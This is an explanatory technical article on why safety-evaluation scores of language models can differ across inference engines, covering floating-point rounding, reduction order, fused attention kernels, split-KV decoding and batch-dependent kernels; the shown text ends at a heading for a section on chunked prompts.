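# Reproducibility of AI safety evaluations across inference kernels and serving stacks

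## Safety scores, model servers and rounded arithmetic

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something its developer doesn't want it to do, usually how often it answers harmful requests. The evaluator sends a fixed list of prompts, labels each answer and publishes the result as a percentage. Readers treat that percentage as a property of the model, which is essentially a file of weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Producing text from the weights requires an inference engine, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp that loads them and does the arithmetic. The engine uses specific kernels (small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor, or GPU), a number format, a chip, and settings for how many requests to process together. The software, hardware and settings that turn weights into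 text are together called the serving stack.

Two serving stacks can run the same weights on the same prompt and return different answers, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. This happens because computers round after each step of arithmetic, and different programs take the steps in different orders. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which surveyed 200 inference engines, treats the choice of engine as a previously undocumented source of variance in evaluation results. Whether the variance is large enough to make a safety score unreliable has to be measured, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "the same result".

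### From a prompt to a percentage

A prompt from such a list might request a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers. The engine splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a small model, each vector is a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, has 36. Each layer has an attention part, which compares a token's vector with those of the tokens before it and mixes in a weighted average of their contents, and a feed-forward part, which multiplies the result by large matrices. Nearly all of this work consists of matrix products. To compute each entry of a matrix product, the kernel multiplies a row of numbers by a column of numbers, pair by pair, and adds up the thousands of products. After the last layer, one more matrix product turns the final vector into logits,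 one score for each token that could come next.

Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, the engine picks the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end-of-answer token or the answer reaches a length limit. The procedure involves no random choice in principle, so evaluators who want a repeatable score from a single run often use it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that it does not give repeatable scores in practice.

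During prefill, the engine processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass and stores the intermediate results that attention needs later. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, processing only the newest token in each pass and reading the stored results for the earlier ones. The mathematics is the same in both phases, but Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the matrices have different shapes. In prefill, the number of rows is the number of requests times the number of tokens in each, while in decode it is the number of requests. Engines choose kernels by shape, so the same token can produce slightly different numbers depending on which phase processed it and how many other requests shared the batch.

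A scorer labels each completed answer "refused" or "complied". The scorer may be a list of stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person. The evaluator then divides the number of "complied" labels by the number of prompts. When the prompts are adversarial, the result is the attack success rate.

Continuous numbers turn into discrete choices more than once along this path. A small change in the logits has no effect on the text at that step if the top token stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes this as the usual case, with near-ties between two tokens as the exception. If the change swaps the top two tokens, the answer contains a different word, and the model computes everything after it from a different text. The label can still stay the same, since two refusals in different words are both refusals.

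### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, in a binary version of scientific notation. Ordinary values have the form ±1.f × 2^e, where f stands for the stored fraction bits and the leading 1 is not stored. The exponent sets the number's scale, and the number of fraction bits sets the format's precision. Representable numbers are evenly spaced between consecutive powers of two, and the spacing doubles at each higher power.

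| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing just above 256 | Unit roundoff u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

The unit roundoff is the largest relative error that a single rounding to the nearest representable number can cause. BF16, which Google designed for machine learning, keeps the range of FP32 (up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸) by giving up precision. FP16 is more precise than BF16, but its largest value is 65,504. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to 1.

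In ordinary arithmetic, addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition is not, because it rounds each intermediate total before the next addition. For example, the only numbers BF16 can represent between 256 and 512 are even integers, so 256 + 1 must round to either 256 or 258. Both are equally close, and the standard rule breaks the tie by choosing the number whose last fraction bit is 0, which here is 256. Adding the second 1 gives the same result, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. But 1 + 1 is exactly 2, which BF16 can add to 256 without rounding, so 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

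The loss compounds in longer sums. When a program adds 1,024 ones to zero one at a time in BF16, the total reaches 256 and stays there. Adding the same ones in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on for ten rounds, gives exactly 1,024.

Numbers closer to those in a real network behave the same way. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is 0.0043, just enough to round the BF16 total up to the next representable number above 1. If each is added to the 1 separately, it is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1. FP32 returns identical bits for both orders in this case, but its totals for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differ in the last place when the order changes. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on training that gives identical bits across platforms, calls the order in which a kernel performs its additions the reduction order. Fused attention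 kernels, for example, work through a prompt in chunks, and the chunk size is part of their reduction order.

Production kernels seldom keep a running total in BF16. In the arrangement that Cankaya reproduced bit for bit in software, the kernel takes BF16 inputs, accumulates their products in FP32, and rounds only the final total to BF16 when it writes the result to memory. With an FP32 total, both groupings of 256, 1 and 1 give 258. Two reduction orders typically differ only in the last few bits of the FP32 total, and the final rounding removes most of these differences because both totals are closest to the same BF16 number.

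Rounding to BF16 does not erase every difference between the totals. If the midpoint between two BF16 neighbours lies between two totals, one rounds up and the other rounds down, and the stored values then differ by a full BF16 step, which is 65,536 FP32 steps. Suppose two totals differ by eight FP32 steps and are equally likely to fall anywhere on the BF16 grid. They would straddle a midpoint roughly once in 8,000 cases. A vector of 3,072 entries would then contain at least one changed value roughly one time in three, and a 100-token prompt passing through 36 layers produces 3,600 vectors at the layer outputs alone. Under these assumptions, some difference almost certainly remains somewhere in the model, though it may not change which token the model chooses.

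### How large the error can become

Numerical analysts have worked out how far a computed sum can stray from the exact one. They start from a simple model of a single addition:

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where fl(a + b) is the computed result, u is the unit roundoff and δ is the relative error of that one step. Johnson (2019), in *Notes on the accuracy of naive summation*, derives the bound for a long sum by following each number through the additions. When a program adds n numbers one after another, the first number takes part in all n − 1 additions, and each addition multiplies it by another factor of the form (1 + δ). The product of those factors differs from 1 by at most about (n − 1)u. Later numbers pass through fewer additions, so the same limit covers them too. Writing s for the exact sum and ŝ for the computed one, and leaving out terms in u² and beyond,

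|ŝ − s| ≤ (n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|.

When the program adds in pairs, then pairs of pairs, each number takes part in at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ additions (the logarithm rounded up to a whole number), and the bound falls to

|ŝ − s| ≤ ⌈log₂ n⌉ · u · Σ|xᵢ|.

The two results are cases of one theorem. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (Hallman and Ipsen, 2022) represents any order of addition as a binary tree, with the inputs as leaves and the total as root, and shows that the worst-case error grows with the tree's height. The tree is tallest when the numbers are added in sequence and shortest when they are added in balanced pairs. High-performance libraries usually use something in between to spread the work over many processors. *A Class of Fast and Accurate Summation Algorithms* (Blanchard, Higham and Mary) covers the common scheme in which the program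 cuts a list of n numbers into blocks of b, sums each block in sequence and then adds up the block totals. For this scheme, the factor in front of u is b + n/b − 2.

For a sum of 3,072 terms, a realistic length for one entry of a matrix product in a small model, the formulas give these limits, as multiples of Σ|xᵢ|:

| Order of addition | Factor in front of u | Limit in BF16 | Limit in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
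| One after another | 3,071 | 12 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Blocks of 128 | 150 | 0.59 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| In pairs | 12 | 0.047 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

A limit above 1 is uninformative because it allows an error larger than all the summands put together. The BF16 column shows why kernels accumulate in FP32.

These bounds describe the worst case. Rounding errors go up about as often as down and partly cancel, so the typical error of a sequential sum grows only with the square root of n, as Johnson notes. However, the bounds are relative to Σ|xᵢ|, the sum of the magnitudes, and many of the products in a neural network have opposite signs. If they nearly cancel, the total is far smaller than Σ|xᵢ|, and the same absolute error is a much larger share of the total.

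The bounds also concern how far a result is from the exact sum, not whether two programs agree. Two reduction orders can both be very accurate and still give results that differ in the last bit. Blanchard and colleagues treat reproducibility and accuracy as distinct objectives, noting that even a very accurate algorithm can return different results on different runs. Better accuracy narrows the gap between two stacks. To close it, the kernels must either add in the same order or, as *CertiSum* sets out, sum without any intermediate rounding and round once at the end, which makes the order irrelevant.

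### Three meanings of "reproducible"

An evaluation can be called reproducible if a second run gives the same bits, the same label on each prompt, or the same overall rate within statistical error. An inspector checking that a server ran the computation its owner claims, which is Cankaya's concern, can use exact bits as proof. A developer who has fixed the model's behaviour on a particular jailbreak wants the label on that prompt to stay the same. Someone comparing two models' published scores needs only the overall rate to be reproducible, and a rate of 10% on 1,000 prompts already has a standard error of almost one percentage point because the prompts are a sample.

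A claim that two runs produce the same bits needs to state the conditions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit, uses "determinism" only for identical results on one machine in one environment, and requires identical results across different hardware for "bitwise reproducibility". Determinism in this sense is fairly common. Cankaya obtained identical bits on repeated runs of unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers after fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the number format, the number of GPUs sharing each layer and the batch size. The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which parallel workers add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya judged these rare in modern engines.

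Balusamy and Mohan (2026), in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, found a source of run-to-run variation in the vLLM code that runs LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that specialise a model for a task. They were evaluating guardrail models, which screen text for toxicity and other violations, when they noticed that identical runs gave different numbers.

If two runs produce the same bits throughout, they also produce the same tokens and, provided the scorer is equally stable, the same labels and rate. But agreement at a later stage doesn't imply agreement at an earlier one. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) compared two sets of FP32 kernels running a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi. The outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, with only about 15 of the 23 fraction bits agreeing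 on average, yet the predicted label never changed. However, the classifier makes a single choice among ten categories, while a language model makes hundreds of choices in a row, each of which depends on the ones before.

Language models also filter out some numerical differences before they reach the final answer, though less strongly. Balusamy and Mohan replayed the LoRA operation on identical inputs, and its FP32 output changed in 97.61% of comparisons. In separate runs, they generated answers to 50 grade-school mathematics problems ten times each under greedy decoding, with three models and two adapter sizes. The text changed in 17.30% of comparisons, and only some of those changes altered whether the answer was correct. When adapted models judged whether online comments were toxic, the reported probability changed in 81.47% of comparisons, and some of the yes-or-no decisions flipped.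 An evaluator who uses such a model as the scorer can therefore get two different labels for the same answer.

The compliance rate can stay the same across two serving stacks even when the labels on individual prompts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts on one stack. On another stack, it refuses 15 of those 100 and complies with 15 that it refused on the first. Both stacks score 10.0%, but 30 labels differ. Comparing only the totals would miss all 30, including any case where the model now gives dangerous instructions.

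A model's score can stay the same even when the text of its answers changes. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on mathematics and programming tests under 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP16 had the same accuracy in all 12 on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, but the length of its answer to a given problem varied across set-ups, with an average standard deviation of 48 tokens.

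Rounding can also change the overall rate. On the same 30 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The short test exaggerates the variation, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. These mathematics results transfer poorly to safety scores, because a rounding difference has thousands of tokens in which to alter a chain of reasoning, whereas a refusal is often clear from the first sentence.

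## How fused attention kernels change the order of addition

Attention is the part of a language model in which the sums grow with the text. For each token it processes, an attention layer adds up one term for every token so far, so a 4,000-token prompt leads to sums of 4,000 terms, and each token of the answer adds another. Inference engines commonly compute these sums with a fused kernel, which performs several operations in one pass to keep intermediate results out of the GPU's main memory. To do that, the kernel splits each sum into pieces, whose size and number vary between kernels, chips and sometimes requests to the same server.

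### Standard attention

An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently. Each head turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors of typically 64 or 128 numbers. To process a token, the head compares its query q with the keys k₁, …, k_N of all the tokens so far, then averages their values v₁, …, v_N:

s_j = q · k_j / √d

p_j = exp(s_j − m) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − m)

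o = Σⱼ p_j v_j

Here d is the length of the query and m is the largest score. The score s_j measures how well key j matches the query. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output o is the weighted average of the values. Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from overflowing and doesn't change the result mathematically, because the factor exp(−m) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Without it, even a score of 12 would cause an overflow in FP16, since exp(12) is about 163,000.

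A standard implementation runs these lines as separate kernels. The first writes all the scores to main memory, the second reads them and writes the weights, and the third reads the weights and averages the values. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the scores of a single head fill about 34 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *FlashAttention* that moving this data takes more time than the arithmetic. An NVIDIA A100 reads its main memory at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second and its on-chip memory about ten times faster, but each of its 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. Their fused kernel never writes the scores to main memory. In a test on GPT-2 medium, it did 13% more arithmetic than the standard version but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

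### The same average, one tile at a time

The obstacle to fusing is the softmax, which needs the largest score and the sum of all the exponentials before it can produce a single final weight. A technique called online softmax gets round this by working with provisional values and correcting them whenever a larger score turns up. For each query, the kernel holds a running maximum m, a running denominator l and a running output O, which start at −∞, 0 and 0. It then goes through the keys and values in tiles of, say, 128 tokens. In the form that Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, gave the algorithm, each tile takes five steps:

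1. Load the tile's keys and values into on-chip memory and compute the scores s_j.
2. Set m_new to the larger of m_old and the highest score in the tile.
3. Compute a provisional weight w_j = exp(s_j − m_new) for each key in the tile.
4. Compute the rescaling factor α = exp(m_old − m_new) and replace l by αl + Σ w_j.
5. Replace O by αO + Σ w_j v_j.

If the highest score so far was 2 and a new tile contains a 5, α is exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the kernel multiplies everything accumulated so far by that factor. If the new tile contains no higher score, α is 1 and the accumulated values are not rescaled. (Dao's printed pseudocode inverts α in step 5, evidently by mistake, since the derivation in the same paper works only with α as written here.) After the last tile, the kernel divides O by l. *FLASH-D* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which each tile is a single key.

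In exact arithmetic the result equals standard attention. Suppose that after some number of tiles

l = Σ exp(s_j − m) and O = Σ exp(s_j − m) v_j,

where the sums run over all the keys so far. When the next tile raises the maximum, multiplying by α turns every old term exp(s_j − m_old) into exp(s_j − m_new), because exp(a) · exp(b) = exp(a + b). Adding the new tile's terms then gives the same two formulas over a longer list of keys. The formulas hold after the first tile, so they hold after the last one, and O/l is then exactly the weighted average that standard attention computes. Dao and colleagues state this as a theorem, and it is the reason people describe FlashAttention as exact, in contrast to methods that skip or approximate some of the scores.

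The proof that FlashAttention computes exact attention relies on two rules: the product of two exponentials is the exponential of their sum, and the terms of a sum can be regrouped freely. Neither rule holds exactly in floating-point arithmetic. The sequence of roundings also differs between versions of FlashAttention. The 2022 version divides by the running softmax sum l after every tile, while Dao's 2023 version divides once at the end, because on an A100 an ordinary arithmetic operation takes about 16 times as long as one inside a matrix product. The two versions compute the same mathematical function but can return different bits.

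### Four keys and three digits

Suppose, for example, that four keys have equal scores, so that every provisional weight is exp(0) = 1, α is always 1 and l ends at 4. Suppose also that the four value vectors have 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, respectively, in the same position, and that the computer rounds the result of every operation to three significant digits, with ties going to the even digit.

| Order of operations | Totals along the way | Result |
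|---|---|---|
| Tiles of one key, division at the end | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 25.0 |
| Tiles of two keys, division at the end | 100, then 100 + 0.8 = 101 | 25.2 |
| Standard attention, division first | 25.0, 25.1, 25.2, 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Exact arithmetic | 101.2 | 25.3 |

With one key per tile, each 0.4 is lost because 100.4 rounds back to 100. With two keys per tile, the second tile's values are first added together to make 0.8, so the total becomes 100.8, which rounds to 101. Dividing by 4 gives 25.25, which rounds to 25.2.

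Standard attention is exact in this example because it divides first, which shrinks the large number before adding the small ones. With other values, dividing first can be less accurate. For 98, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing at the end gives 98.3 and then 24.6, which is correct to three digits. Dividing first gives 24.5, because each contribution of 0.025 is lost to rounding when added to 24.5.

Real kernels usually accumulate in FP32, which has about seven significant digits, so the rounding differences appear in later digits. The tiled sum is a version of the block scheme for which Blanchard and colleagues derived an error bound, with each tile as a block. For a context of 4,096 keys, tiles of 128 produce 32 partial sums and tiles of 64 produce 64. The 2022 FlashAttention algorithm sets the tile width to M/(4d), where M is the size of the on-chip memory and d is the head dimension, so the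 same source code adds in a different order on a chip with more on-chip memory.

### When the maximum changes the rounding

Tile size can affect rounding as well as the order of addition. The units that multiply matrices on a GPU or similar chip take 16-bit inputs, so the kernel has to round each provisional weight, exp(s_j − m), before multiplying it by a value vector. The weight depends on m, the running maximum at that moment, which can change with tile size. *Programming AMD XDNA™ NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fused kernel for the AI processors in AMD laptops, shows this rounding to BF16 as a step of the algorithm.

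Suppose a key's score is 1.0 below the maximum in its tile, and the next tile contains a score 0.3 above that maximum. The kernel rounds exp(−1) = 0.36788 to the nearest BF16 number, 0.36719, and later rescaling by exp(−0.3) gives an effective weight of 0.27202. If one wider tile holds all these keys, the kernel instead rounds exp(−1.3) = 0.27253 to 0.27344. The two weights differ by about 0.5%, or about 87,000 times the FP32 unit roundoff. Adding in FP32 doesn't remove this difference, because the rounding to BF16 happens before the addition. Over thousands of keys, such errors go in both directions and largely cancel.

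Newer kernels add further variants. The exponential has become the slow step. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) reports that each processor in an NVIDIA B200 can do 8,192 matrix-multiply operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. FlashAttention-4, a kernel from 2026, therefore computes 10–25% of each row's exponentials with a cubic polynomial on other circuits. The relative error is at most 0.000088, which is small compared with BF16 rounding and would push at most about one weight in 45 to a neighbouring BF16 number. To save rescaling work, the kernel also keeps using an outdated maximum until the true one exceeds it by more than a set threshold, according to *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026). The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) fixes the shift after the first block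 of keys in its version for text generation models. The shift cancels in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it affects how each weight rounds, so two kernels with identical tiles and order of addition can still produce different results.

### Splitting a long context during decode

During prefill, a kernel has thousands of queries to spread over the chip's processors. During decode, each request has a single new query per head. A model with eight key-value heads (sets of keys and values, which several query heads may share) then offers only eight independent jobs for one request, while an NVIDIA H100 has 132 processors. Split-KV decoding puts the idle ones to work by dividing the context itself. Each processor runs the tiled algorithm on its own stretch of keys and returns a finished partial output o together with one number, ℓ = m + log l, where l is that stretch's denominator. A second step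 merges the partial results. *FoldAttention* (2026) gives the rule for two of them, which the FlashInfer, LeanAttention and Hydragen kernels also use:

o_merged = (exp(ℓ₁) o₁ + exp(ℓ₂) o₂) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

ℓ_merged = log(exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

The rule is exact because exp(ℓ₁) is the sum of exp(s_j) over the first stretch, and exp(ℓ₁) o₁ is the sum of exp(s_j) v_j over the same keys. Adding the corresponding sums for the two stretches therefore gives the full denominator and numerator. In practice, the kernel first subtracts the larger of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ from both to avoid overflow, just as it subtracts m from the scores.

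The number of splits also affects the order of addition. In the three-digit example, changing it changes the result even when the keys, values and number of digits kept stay the same. A single split that adds one key at a time gives 25.0. Two splits give partial outputs of 50.0 and 0.4, each weighted by one half, which merge to 25.0 + 0.2 = 25.2. Four splits of one key each give 25.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 25.3.

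Engines usually set the number of splits automatically. In FlashAttention-3, a few lines of code choose it for speed, based on the context length, the batch size and the number of key-value heads. *Sequence-Aware Split Heuristic to Mitigate SM Underutilization in FlashAttention-3 Low-Head-Count Decoding* (2026) proposes a patch to this code. The existing code considered splitting only from 640 tokens on. The patch also splits contexts of 512 tokens for models with one or two key-value heads, which proved faster, but still doesn't split contexts of 128, 256 or 384 tokens. An engine that adopts the patch will add in a different order for some requests, even though the weights, the chip and the number format stay the same. The number of splits and the boundaries between them can also change in the middle of an answer, because the context grows with every generated token. A kernel with a fixed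 split size also adds splits as the context grows, but the earlier boundaries stay where they are.

Kernel developers generally acknowledge that changing the order of addition can change the results. *Block-GTQ* (2026), which compresses stored keys and values, processes the context in parts and merges the results in a second kernel. The paper says that this fast path changes the order of floating-point operations, so it doesn't assume bitwise agreement with its earlier kernels. It checks the deployed kernel by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

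### Less accurate, or only different?

The first measurement to attract attention, in *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (Golden, Hsia and colleagues, 2024), suggested that fused kernels are less accurate than unfused ones. If that were true in general, an evaluator could treat the unfused result as correct and any departure from it as an error. Golden, Hsia and colleagues wanted to know whether FlashAttention contributes to loss spikes, sudden jumps in a model's error that can force a training run to stop and restart. The original kernel accepts only FP16 and BF16, so they re-implemented the algorithm with adjustable precision. They fed random queries, keys and values to this version and to standard attention, and compared both with standard attention in FP64, a 64-bit format precise enough to serve as the reference. In BF16, the fused version deviated from the reference about ten times as much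 as the standard one.

"Is Flash Attention Stable?" suggests that the rescaling steps may cause the numerical deviation between Flash Attention and standard attention. Two of its results fit that explanation. The deviation grew with sequence length at a fixed tile size, and it shrank with larger tiles, which require fewer rescalings. The paper also compares text-to-image models trained with each kind of attention. Their weights drifted apart, but two to five times less than when the training precision changed, and no faster than between two runs with different random starting weights.

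The tenfold figure is a limited guide to deployed language models. It comes from random inputs, which lack the outliers found in real activations. Golden and colleagues also took the maximum difference over the whole output matrix, so a single entry determines the result. The model they trained generates images, and they compared its weights.

Citing interest in this question, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) ran their own test in *FlashAttention-3* and got the opposite result. They used the production kernels in FP16 and made 0.1% of the input entries much larger to imitate outliers. They measured the root mean squared error, which averages over all entries, against an FP64 reference. Standard attention had an error of 0.00032, while FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 both had 0.00019. They attribute the lower error to the fused kernels keeping intermediate softmax results in FP32,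 whereas the standard implementation rounds them to FP16 between steps.

Shah and colleagues were testing their own product, but their explanation is sound. A fused kernel keeps its running totals on the chip, where FP32 adds little overhead, while an unfused kernel has to write intermediate results to memory, usually in 16 bits. The precision of the running totals may also explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. A fused kernel that keeps l and O in BF16 rounds them coarsely at every tile, and the error would grow with longer sequences and smaller tiles, as Golden and colleagues saw. Fusing therefore doesn't by itself make attention less accurate. There is no special reason to treat the unfused result as the correct one, and Shah and colleagues' evidence suggests that it is often less accurate than the fused result.

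The number format affects numerical error far more than fusing does. In the same test, FlashAttention-3 in FP8, an 8-bit format, had an error of 0.0091, about 48 times its error in FP16. *FoldAttention* reports that storing keys and values in FP8 raises the output error by a factor of 27 to 133. Two stacks that serve a model in BF16 with different attention kernels produce much closer results to each other than either does to a stack that has switched to FP8 without notice.

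Wang and colleagues more recently measured the error of a kernel that does keep its scores and softmax state in BF16. They compared its output with FP32 attention on random inputs, using a context of 2,048 tokens. As the standard deviation of the inputs rose from 0.25 to 4, the mean absolute error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0883, while the correlation with the reference stayed above 0.998. They interpret this as degradation that appears only with unusually large scores, but the outputs also grow with the inputs. With small inputs, the weights are nearly equal, so the output is an average of hundreds of values and its typical size is below 0.01. With large inputs, one key gets most of the weight, so the output is close to a copy of a single value and its typical size is about 3. On this rough estimate, the error is between 1% and 3% of a typical output at both ends of the range.

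All of these tests used synthetic inputs, and two studies of training show what such tests can miss. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces failed training runs to BF16 rounding errors in FlashAttention's output, which are biased in one direction when several keys tie for the highest score. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for the first half, then the gradients grew a thousandfold and the model ended up measurably worse than an identical one trained with FP32 attention. By that point, two of its 24 layers had scores in the tens of thousands and put almost all their weight on a single key. As Chen and colleagues point out, developers validate attention kernels on random, well-behaved inputs. Such inputs never produce these extreme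 attention patterns.

Most of the damage in that run came from the backward pass, which computes gradients and isn't used to answer prompts. But one cause was in the forward pass, which serving also uses. To save an instruction, FlashAttention-3 scales a score and subtracts the maximum in one operation with a single rounding, so the highest score comes out as a tiny number instead of exactly zero. This changes a weight by less than one part in a million for scores below 10, but can change it by about 0.3% at 50,000. FlashAttention-2 has a build option, off by default, that avoids the problem, so even two builds of the same version can differ in their arithmetic.

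Shah and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared attention outputs, and Golden and colleagues also compared trained weights. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* notes that FlashAttention-4's polynomial was checked value by value, with no measurement on a whole model. No one in these comparisons counted how many words of an answer changed when one attention kernel replaced another, or sent a model a harmful prompt. An error of 0.00019 in one layer's output can't be converted into a number of changed refusals without knowing how the error passes through later layers and how far apart the top two logits are.

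## How batching, caching and parallelism change the order of addition

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they don't always finish in the same order. If each thread added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would change from run to run. This was long the usual explanation for why language models give varying answers at temperature 0. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote that he had believed it.

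Horace He corrected this explanation in September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Atomic additions, which add numbers in order of arrival, do make results unpredictable, but the kernels that generate text almost never need them. A short program in the post multiplies the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and checks that the result is identical, bit for bit, every time. The shape of the input does change the result, because it determines how kernels divide up their sums. Batches are larger on a busy server, so the numbers for the same request can be added in a different order.

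In a second test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row differed by up to 1,669. The difference is large in absolute terms because the test uses numbers as large as 1,000. Each result is the sum of 4,096 products whose magnitudes total about 2 billion, so the difference is less than one millionth of that total.

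A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on the size of the batch or on what else is in it. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant. A server can therefore be deterministic, meaning that the same requests in the same batches always produce the same outputs, and still give a user different answers to the same prompt. This happens because other users' requests change the batch.

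Thinking Machines Lab tested this by generating 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. There were 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same, which is good evidence that batch dependence caused the variation.

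One prompt can't show how common such changes are. In the self-published book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports running one prompt through the much smaller Qwen3-8B in five batch contexts. One answer diverged from the others at token 58, but five repeats of the experiment produced no differences.

Text generation doesn't usually need atomic additions, but vLLM's code for LoRA adapters uses them, and Balusamy and Mohan found differences between identical runs of that code. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the engine's batch-invariant mode now replaces these atomic additions with eight partial sums added in a fixed order.

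### Small batches and split sums

Under continuous batching, the engine admits new requests and removes completed ones between steps (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026, *CoRun*). The batch size can therefore change at every token of an answer.

RMSNorm is the simplest operation this affects. It rescales a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, so for a vector of 4,096 numbers the kernel adds 4,096 squares. With hundreds of tokens in the batch, each of the GPU's processors can sum whole vectors by itself. With only a few tokens, that approach would leave most processors idle, so a fast kernel may split each vector among several of them and then combine the partial sums.

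Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect with two processors adding rows of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch has four rows, each row stays on one processor, which computes a + b + c + d in sequence. If the batch has one row, one processor computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two totals. For the numbers 256, 1, 1 and 1 in BF16, the first order gives 256 and the second gives 258.

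Matrix multiplication involves the same trade-off. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles, often 128 by 128 entries, and assigns each tile to a processor. An H100 has 132 processors. If a layer has 4,096 output columns and the batch has at most 128 rows, the output has only 4,096 / 128 = 32 tiles, so 100 processors would be idle. The kernel may then use split-K, where K is the length of each sum. It splits each sum into, say, four parts and assigns them to different processors, which creates 128 jobs. If each output entry is a sum of 12,288 products, each of the four processors adds 3,072 of them, and a further step adds the four partial sums.

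A batch of 1,024 rows produces 8 × 32 = 256 tiles. That is enough to occupy the whole GPU, so the kernel can add all 12,288 products on one processor without splitting the sum.

One extra request can trigger the switch. Suppose the kernel always uses as many splits as fit on the 132 processors. Going from 128 rows to 129 doubles the number of tiles to 64 and reduces the splits from four to two. Each request normally contributes one row during decode, so another user's request could change the order of addition halfway through an answer. Real libraries use more complicated rules, many of them undocumented, and may also change the tile size or the matrix instruction. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the fastest kernels at a batch size of one usually don't use the GPU's matrix units. Attention kernels split the context for the same reason, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows kernel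 code in which the number of splits depends on the batch size.

In most kernels, the content of the other requests in a batch does not affect a token's result. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard matrix-multiplication and RMSNorm kernels as position-invariant, meaning that at a fixed batch shape a token gets the same result in any position. An evaluator who can repeat the same batches on the same machine can therefore generally expect bit-identical results.

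Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, tested whether batching changes the answers of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, run in BF16 on one GPU. No answers changed when they reran 60 prompts one at a time, but 104 of 150 changed within 128 tokens when they decoded prompts in batches of four. The batches also required padding, which adds filler tokens to shorter prompts to match the length of the longest. Padding prompts but running them one at a time changed 102 of the 150 answers, so the number of prompts in a batch may not be the main cause.

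### Chunked prompts and cached prefixes

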